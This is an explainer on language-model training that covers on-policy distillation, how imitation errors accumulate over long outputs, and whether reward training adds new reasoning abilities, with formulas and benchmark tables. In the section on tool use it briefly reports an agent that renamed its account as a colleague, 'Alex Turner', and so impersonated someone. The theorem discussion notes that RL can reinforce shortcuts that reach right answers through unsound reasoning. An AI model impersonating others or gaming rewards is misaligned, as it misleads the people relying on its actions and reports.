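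DeepSeek and Z.ai disagree on how many tokens to score at each position. GLM-5's reward scores only the token the student sampled, which *DeepSeek-V4* calls noisy and often unstable. In the prime number example, a single sample of A gets a reward of −2.30, and pushing A down raises everything else, including the wrong answer D, by 0.12. Later samples correct this on average. DeepSeek instead computes the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, which removes this source of noise.

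Comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary requires a great deal of data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per number, one teacher's probabilities for a million-token text would take up 200 gigabytes. DeepSeek saves the much smaller output of the teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. Other developers can now choose how much of the vocabulary to compare using standard software. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Hugging Face tools with settings for this, the share of student-written text, and the divergence.

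### What the teacher can't supply

The loss is lowest when the student is identical to the teacher, so the plain method gives no reason to expect the student to surpass the teacher. The AIME 2024 scores fit this. Qwen's student reached 74.4%, while its possible teachers scored 81.4% and 85.7%. The Thinking Machines student reached 70%, while its teacher had scored 76.0% in Qwen's tests. Nie's student surpassed its teacher, but that teacher was a damaged copy of the student's starting model.

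Variants of on-policy distillation may do better than the plain method. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained a student with 0.6 billion weights on logic puzzles, using a teacher with 8 billion weights that solved 64.5% of them. With plain on-policy distillation, the student improved, then collapsed midway and finished below the teacher, but it overtook the teacher when trained with the paper's variant.

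A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Song and Zheng cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which improving the teacher at first helped a student of fixed size and training budget, then made it worse. Those experiments used fixed text from pretraining, so the turning point may differ when the student trains on text it generates itself.

The method also requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. A developer who can only buy finished answers from another model can use them for SFT but can't score the student's tokens with them. Human experts are even less suitable as teachers, since nobody can say what probability they would have given each token. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which is easy to arrange within one developer's family of models and harder across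 companies.

The most serious limit for the third view is that on-policy distillation, like RL, barely changes the probability of tokens the student almost never produces. If the student in the prime number example gave C a probability of one in a billion, sampling C would earn a reward of about 19.6, but the expected push on C would be only about 0.00000002. DeepSeek's full-vocabulary calculation doesn't change this, because it computes the same average without the noise. Forward KL at the same state would push C up by 0.34. Song and Zheng describe several methods that address this limit by adding the teacher's preferred tokens at selected points in the student's answer.

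*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with artificial facts and four student models. Some teachers could combine several known facts in one answer, which the students could not yet do. Their students learned this skill well, scoring 79.10% on kinds of combination that had not appeared in training, against 0.72% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. Other teachers knew additional facts, but their students recalled only 13.12% of these, against 0.03% for the comparison group. A likely reason is that a student can by chance produce a new way of combining familiar facts, one plausible token at a time, while an unfamiliar name or date may depend on a token it would never generate.

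## Do an imitator's mistakes accumulate over long outputs?

The oldest argument for training a model on its own outputs is that small copying errors grow over a long task. Suppose that, in states the demonstrator visits, a learner has a chance $e$ of departing from the demonstrator at each step, and that it loses one point for each wrong step. Ross and Bagnell proved that over a task of $H$ steps, a learner trained only on fixed demonstrations can lose as much as $eH^2$ points. If an expert also corrects the learner in the states the learner reaches, as in DAgger, the learner can achieve the error rate $e$ there too. It then loses only about $eH$ points, provided it can recover from a mistake. With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, $eH^2$ is 10 points and $eH$ is 0.1.

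Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain where the square comes from. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If it is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. Its average loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\ \le\ eH^2$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin.

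| Steps in the task | Bound for copying, $eH^2$ | Average loss if the learner never recovers | Average loss if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

The last column applies only if mistakes can be repaired. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can reduce total reward if the expert acts from then on. DAgger's bound is proportional to $\mu H$. If the worst a coding agent can do is make a bad edit under version control, $\mu$ is small. If it can delete the only copy of a database, $\mu$ is large, and when $\mu$ is as large as $H$, DAgger's bound is quadratic too.

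### LeCun's argument

In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied a simpler version of this argument to language models, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a chance $e$ of making the answer wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.001$, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000.

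Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that this formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself. From the same assumptions, they draw the more hopeful conclusion that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the longest task it can finish with probability $s$ has about $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, about ten times as many.

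LeCun's formula applies to any model that writes one token after another, including one trained with RL, so it isn't a reason to prefer reward over imitation. Its result also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Choosing a synonym departs from the demonstration but rarely ruins an answer. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote 10,000 tokens per AIME problem, its score of 79.8% would imply, under the formula, only one fatal error in about 44,000 tokens.

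Errors aren't independent in practice either. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers and asked them to carry it out. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few hard ones, which differed between models. Asking for each move in isolation kept earlier errors out of the context but also removed any chance of correcting them, and o4-mini couldn't get beyond 143-move puzzles this way. When it also looked up to eight moves ahead and combined several predictions, it could solve 195-move puzzles. On *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026).

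### When copying is enough

Rajaraman and Foster reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether loss must grow with the square of the horizon $H$. Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with a finite set of states $S$, where the learner doesn't know in advance how its actions change the state. They prove that for any learner there is some task on which its loss is at least about $|S|H^2/N$ after $N$ runs, even if the learner can act for itself and ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. Copying fixed demonstrations from a deterministic expert already achieves that rate, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case. The bound holds because a learner in a state it has never visited doesn't know what the expert would do or what its own actions will lead to, and the proof uses a task in which arbitrary choices in such states cause the largest possible loss. DAgger's linear bound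 assumes that mistakes are recoverable, and this proof doesn't, so the two results are compatible.

Foster and colleagues obtain a better result for copying by analysing whole runs rather than single steps. A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and a candidate model would leave the demonstrator's path in 10% of its runs. Its chance of reproducing 100 independent demonstrations is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000, so training is very unlikely to select it. The number of steps in each demonstration doesn't enter this calculation. For $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models, the loss is at most about

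$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward available in a task. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, $R$ is 1 and the bound doesn't grow with the horizon. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly.

This doesn't contradict the older bound, because very different learners can have the same error rate per step. With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, about one run in ten might contain a mistake, or one run in 1,000 might be wrong throughout. If the learner never recovers, the average loss is 4.9 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The older bound uses only the rate per step, so it has to allow for the worse case.

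The result has several conditions:

- Training minimises the log loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss.
- The problem is well specified, meaning that one of the candidate models behaves exactly like the demonstrator.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range as tasks get longer.
- The model uses the same weights at every step. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$, which brings back the square when every step earns reward.

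An imitator's error can also grow with the square of the output length when the demonstrator's choices are partly random and every step earns reward, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate models, access to an expert during training can't improve on copying demonstrations.

Experiments tested the prediction by copying RL-trained experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. With total reward held to the same range, the imitators' losses did not grow as the tasks got longer. A simpler experiment on text generation gave mostly similar but less clear results.

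### Why physical control is harder

A language model can reproduce a demonstrated token exactly, but a robot can only approximate a demonstrated steering angle, so an argument about exact matches doesn't apply to continuous control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in continuous control, the learner's error when it acts can be larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor exponential in the number of steps, $H$. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, a deviation of 0.001 would grow to almost 14 after 100 steps.

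An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would copy the expert badly. Any smooth policy that copies the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable, so its corrections enlarge the deviation. The result covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same kind of noise in every state. If the system can be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's runs avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

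Mistakes can be kept from accumulating without data from the learner's own runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that in stable systems, it is enough for the policy to choose several actions at a time and carry them out without checking the state in between. In less stable systems, adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording works, because the demonstrations then show the expert recovering from small deviations. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as repeatedly consulting the expert. This weakens the case for on-policy data specifically, since off-policy data can also contain mistakes and corrections.

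### Which result fits a language model?

Foster's setting is the closest to a language model writing a single answer, because tokens are discrete, SFT uses the log loss, and a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The model also knows how its actions change the state, since each token is added to the text. Rajaraman and colleagues show that such knowledge lowers the worst-case loss, but their bounds still grow with the number of states. For a language model, that is the number of possible texts, so the bounds are too loose to be useful.

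The doubtful condition is good specification, which requires that the student be able to match the demonstrator. A small student may be unable to match a much larger teacher, and no model can match a person who consulted a document missing from the prompt. Human writers also differ from one another, so as a group they resemble a single demonstrator whose responses to the same prompt vary randomly.

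Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends on how its output is used. A model can't delete a token, but it can write "wait" and correct the mistake before giving a final answer. SFT can teach this if the demonstrations include corrections, as R1's do and polished textbook solutions don't. If a program sends each sentence to a customer as the model writes it, the correction may come too late.

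Tool use brings a language model closer to Rajaraman's setting, because the model has to discover what its actions do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Ordinary demonstrations would not show how to continue from there. Simchowitz's exponential result would apply directly only to a model that controls something continuous, such as a robot arm.

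### Errors left in the context

None of these bounds measures how often a real language model makes a second mistake because of the first. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 32 billion weights, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns.

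To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each new turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate on long, correct histories, and those with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

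Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL makes models less likely to continue patterns in their context, or that reasoning afresh at each turn reduces the influence of earlier answers. Most of the Qwen3 sizes they studied had learned to reason by distillation from larger models, so RL on the model itself doesn't seem necessary to avoid the effect. For models that didn't reason, removing older turns from the context helped.

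Reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on selected problems from two mathematics competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | AIME 2024, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
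|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 33.1% | 11.9% | 19.6% | 10.1% |

The weaker models lost a large part of their accuracy, and telling them that the draft was wrong generally didn't restore it. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without it. The AIME figures come from only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each. The drafts came from three selected models, not always from the model being tested, so the figures measure the effect of reading errors more than the effect of making them.

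The training signal doesn't explain the pattern either. The R1-distilled model learned to reason by SFT alone, while Qwen3-32B had been through RL, yet both did much worse when given a wrong draft. The task may explain why this result differs from Sinha's. Cheng's models had to read and judge the draft, while Sinha's reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

### Errors that change the world

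Agents correct many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, the recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. In runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time if they recovered from every error, but 18.0% if they recovered from only some.

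These figures contradict LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent, but partial recovery only slows the exponential decline in the chance of a correct output as length grows. If a model erred on average once in 1,000 steps and repaired 54.8% of its errors, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a lasting error would be 64%, compared with 37% if it repaired none.

Studies of failed runs fit the classical argument better. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failures of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A sample of failures leaves out the errors that agents repaired, so it can't show how often an early mistake makes a run fail. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared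 success by the position of the first error and found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that looked ahead recovered wherever the first error occurred.

Deleting errors from an agent's history to prevent self-conditioning can remove information needed for a repair. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents mid-task, restored the environment exactly, and let another model continue. In 319 cases, an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. With an added truthful note giving the correct value, the new model got 66% of upcoming entries right, compared with 51% with a note that had no useful content. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan.

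A second experiment also varied the environment. When a database change had not taken effect, a message reporting success led to a 28% completion rate, and a message reporting failure led to 45%. When the change had taken effect, the success message led to 49% and the failure message to 38%. Sinha's running-total task had no environment outside the text, so correcting the history also removed the error itself.

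### An experiment that would settle it

None of these measurements isolates the effect of imitation, because none compares models that start from the same weights and differ only in their training. A decisive experiment would train four copies of one base model on the same long tool-using tasks. One copy would learn by SFT from a teacher's successful runs, and another by SFT from runs in which the same teacher repairs deliberately inserted mistakes. The other two would train on their own runs, one with that teacher's labels at each step and one with only a reward.

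The researchers would first match the copies' error rates on states the teacher visits, then measure each copy's loss on its own runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. They could also freeze runs partway through, as Pakhomov and colleagues did, and vary the errors in the history separately from those in the environment. This would show whether a copy fails because its earlier mistakes are in its history or because they changed the environment.

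If the classical worst case describes language models, going from 10 to 100 steps should multiply the loss by nearly 100 for the copy trained on successful runs and by about 10 for the copy trained with labels on its own runs. If Foster's conditions hold, the two losses should grow at similar rates, and a gap should appear only when the teacher is too large for the base model to match. If SFT on repaired mistakes did as well as training on the model's own runs, the benefit would come from practice at recovery, regardless of who made the mistakes.

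## Does reward training add abilities, and do they carry over to changed tasks?

R1-Zero's average score on AIME rose sharply during RL. The model may have learned to solve problems that were out of its reach, or it may have become more reliable on problems it used to solve only occasionally. Zhao and colleagues call the first effect "effective support expansion" and the second "policy reshaping". An answer counts as out of reach if it's too rare to turn up in the number of attempts allowed.

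### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually measure reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Since nobody knows $p$, the standard method is to sample $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

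$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ answers from the sample with no correct answer. With 3 correct answers in 1,024, the estimate of pass@256 is 0.58. Putting $p=3/1024$ into the simpler formula gives 0.53. This shortcut underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt, while a trained version always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

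| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model is better if the user can make 256 attempts and has a verifier to pick out the correct one. After training, the model reliably solves half the problems but can no longer solve the other half, and pass@1 shows only the improvement.

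### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, all trained by RL without an SFT stage. The RL versions did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

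Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of the same 23 problems and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the RL model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical answers. This test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a single step that is unlikely but decisive. If a model gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gives one of those tokens a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.13.

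The base models' lead at large $k$ is also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In a controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with six RL algorithms. All six trained versions had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on unseen problems from the same source as the training set. Pass@256 declined more clearly when they trained longer with GRPO.

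| Model | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| After 150 GRPO steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

At 128 prompts per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the unseen ones. Much of the later training therefore looks like memorisation, and the repetition may have caused some of the narrowing. Less varied answers also explain part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

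They conclude that current RL methods draw on reasoning the base model already has, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add to it. They explain this by the way RL explores, which is guided by the text the base model already tends to produce. Most text that differs from this is nonsense and earns no reward, so training rarely finds a new approach to reinforce.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

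A large $k$ also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a four-option multiple-choice question, it would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

To check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL version did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL version. The curves were similar on programming tests, which a model can hardly pass by luck.

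In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) and the final answer are both correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of the same model, using an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. The RL-trained version scored higher at every $k$ up to 1,024.

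They also prove a result about why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the model's reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{unsound}]=-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

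where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, sound reasoning gets a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. With $p_c=0.1$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are +1.87 and −0.21.

In that example, half of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and each earns the same advantage (+2.13) as a right answer from sound reasoning. Under the theorem, RL can therefore still strengthen a particular shortcut that usually reaches the right answer, even while unsound reasoning becomes less likely on average. The theorem also assumes that the model sometimes reasons correctly, so it explains how RL could make sound reasoning more common but doesn't show that RL can produce a solution the base model never writes.

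The disagreement over sound reasoning is partly about how solutions were checked. Yue's team read solutions to a few dozen problems to see whether any was sound. Wen's team used a model judge trained on R1's answers, which let them check far more, but one mistaken approval among 1,024 attempts is enough to credit a model with solving a problem. They confirmed some of the judge's decisions by hand, but the judge might still be biased towards the explicit style of an RL-trained model over the terser solutions of a base model. People could test this by grading a random sample of both models' correct answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

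### When coverage grows

The result may also depend on how long the training lasts and what it includes. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reported that prolonged RL widened coverage, mainly on tasks where the base model had solved few problems. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. Yue's GRPO run lost coverage the longer it trained, so longer training alone isn't enough. But all 2,000 of its problems were in mathematics, so it didn't test longer training across several fields.

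Cheng's team trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each test question from both the original and the trained models. BoxNet is a planning test in which the model must give a sequence of moves that delivers boxes to their targets.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
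| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming), Qwen | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The changes on AIME at 1,024 attempts are too small to support either side. Qwen's drop on the 2024 exam comes from two problems that the trained model never solved. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved one three times and the other once. Qwen's gain on the 2025 exam comes from two other problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.5 for each change, so chance could easily explain both.

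BoxNet is better evidence that reward training adds abilities. On one problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. Its original success rate could still have been up to about 0.29%, at 95% confidence, but even then the increase is more than 200-fold. In one pair of answers that Cheng's team compared, the original model's plan delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan delivered all three boxes, including an intermediate stop required for the blue one.

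The original Gemma could evidently plan a move, but not one that met every condition at once. When a task combines known steps, it can be hard to distinguish a new ability from better reliability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, far too rarely for pass@1024 to detect. If RL on shorter tasks raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete the long task 36% of the time. The training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but to users the model will seem to have gained a new ability.

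The on-policy distillation experiment with artificial facts gives some evidence that a model can learn new combinations, but the student models learned from a teacher, so it isn't evidence that reward alone is enough. Cheng's team also used OMEGA, a mathematics test with separate parts for exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation, but they report only an average. That average rose from 11.4% to 17.7% for Qwen after RL on mathematics and barely changed for Gemma.

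### Whether the methods are new

To look for new methods, Cheng's team also had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by main strategy, using 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of 16 answers.

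That 12.7% probably overstates how much was new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second set of 16 answers from the same base model would also contain strategies missing from the first, so the trained model's figure is evidence of new strategies only if it is higher than the figure for that second set.

Cheng and colleagues argue that reweighting existing strategies can explain both the gains and the losses in coverage. At large $k$, pass@k depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in $k$ attempts. Coverage grows when RL makes those rare successes more common, and shrinks when RL suppresses the strategies that produce them. Because their proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, it shows that coverage can grow without new ones but can't rule out that RL sometimes creates them.

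A stronger test would use problems whose answers can't be guessed and draw many more samples from the base model. If the base model failed on all of 300,000 samples, its success rate would very likely be below one in 100,000. If RL then made the same model succeed most of the time, calling the result reweighting would have little practical meaning. RL would still need some way to reach the first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, and Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, which alternates RL with SFT on the hardest questions. If a method like ReLIFT succeeded, its success would be partly due to the demonstrations used in SFT.

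### A changed rule

Coverage does not measure whether a skill carries over to a changed task. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model must make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. For example, a jack, 8, 3 and 2 can make 24 as 10 + 8 + 3 × 2 under the training rule and as 11 + 8 + 3 + 2 under the test rule. The prompt always stated the rule, but a model trained under only one rule could answer correctly in training without using that part of the prompt.

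In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. Chu's team also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it in New York and tested it in other cities.

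They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates, except in the navigation rows with new directions, which show the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Changed task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
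| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved performance in every case, while further SFT reduced it. The SFT model's 1.3% on navigation from text suggests that it kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for relative ones, which would be more a failure to follow instructions than a loss of spatial skill. With the new card values, RL added only 3 to 3.5 points, so the trained model still failed most of the time.

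Besides using a different training signal, RL let the model revise its answers. A verifier commented on each answer, and the model could try again with its earlier answers and the comments still in the prompt. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL improved performance on the text card game with new values by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed ten attempts with the same amount of computation. Practice at revising after feedback therefore seems to account for much of RL's advantage in this game.

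The result also depended on the initial SFT. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't extract a solution from. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the changed rule. On the card game with images, SFT did worse than RL even under the training rule, and ten more runs with different settings didn't fix this. The paper's title is too broad for what the experiment tested, because its successful RL models had all learned from demonstrations first.

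### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer from mathematics to programming or planning, a larger change than new card values. According to Cheng and colleagues, RL on mathematics transferred more broadly than SFT and preserved other abilities better in the paper's controlled experiments. Cheng's team then trained two base models on Huan's data. They used the 48,000 problems described above for RL, and for SFT they used 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B and filtered for correctness.

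| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: RL | Gemma: before | Gemma: SFT | Gemma: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 63.0% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 18.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 30.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 56.1% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 61.8% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 49.6% | 65.0% |
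| Science (a separate test) | 42.2% | 0.0% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% | 4.1% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 52.6% |

RL improved Qwen on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four, while SFT improved Qwen on four and Gemma on none. RL transferred better overall, but mathematics training was as likely to hurt as to help, and its effect depended on the model. For example, RL lowered Qwen's ToolUse score by 8 points and raised Gemma's by 9.

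The SFT scores should also be read with caution. Qwen scored 0.0% on Science after SFT, yet its GPQA score rose by almost 14 points, so it hadn't lost its knowledge of science. The Science test allowed at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and a model trained to reason at length may have run out of space or used the wrong format. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's and raised Qwen's AIME score much more than RL did. Comparing SFT and RL versions of Qwen with equal AIME scores would show whether SFT transfers worse or had just changed the model more.

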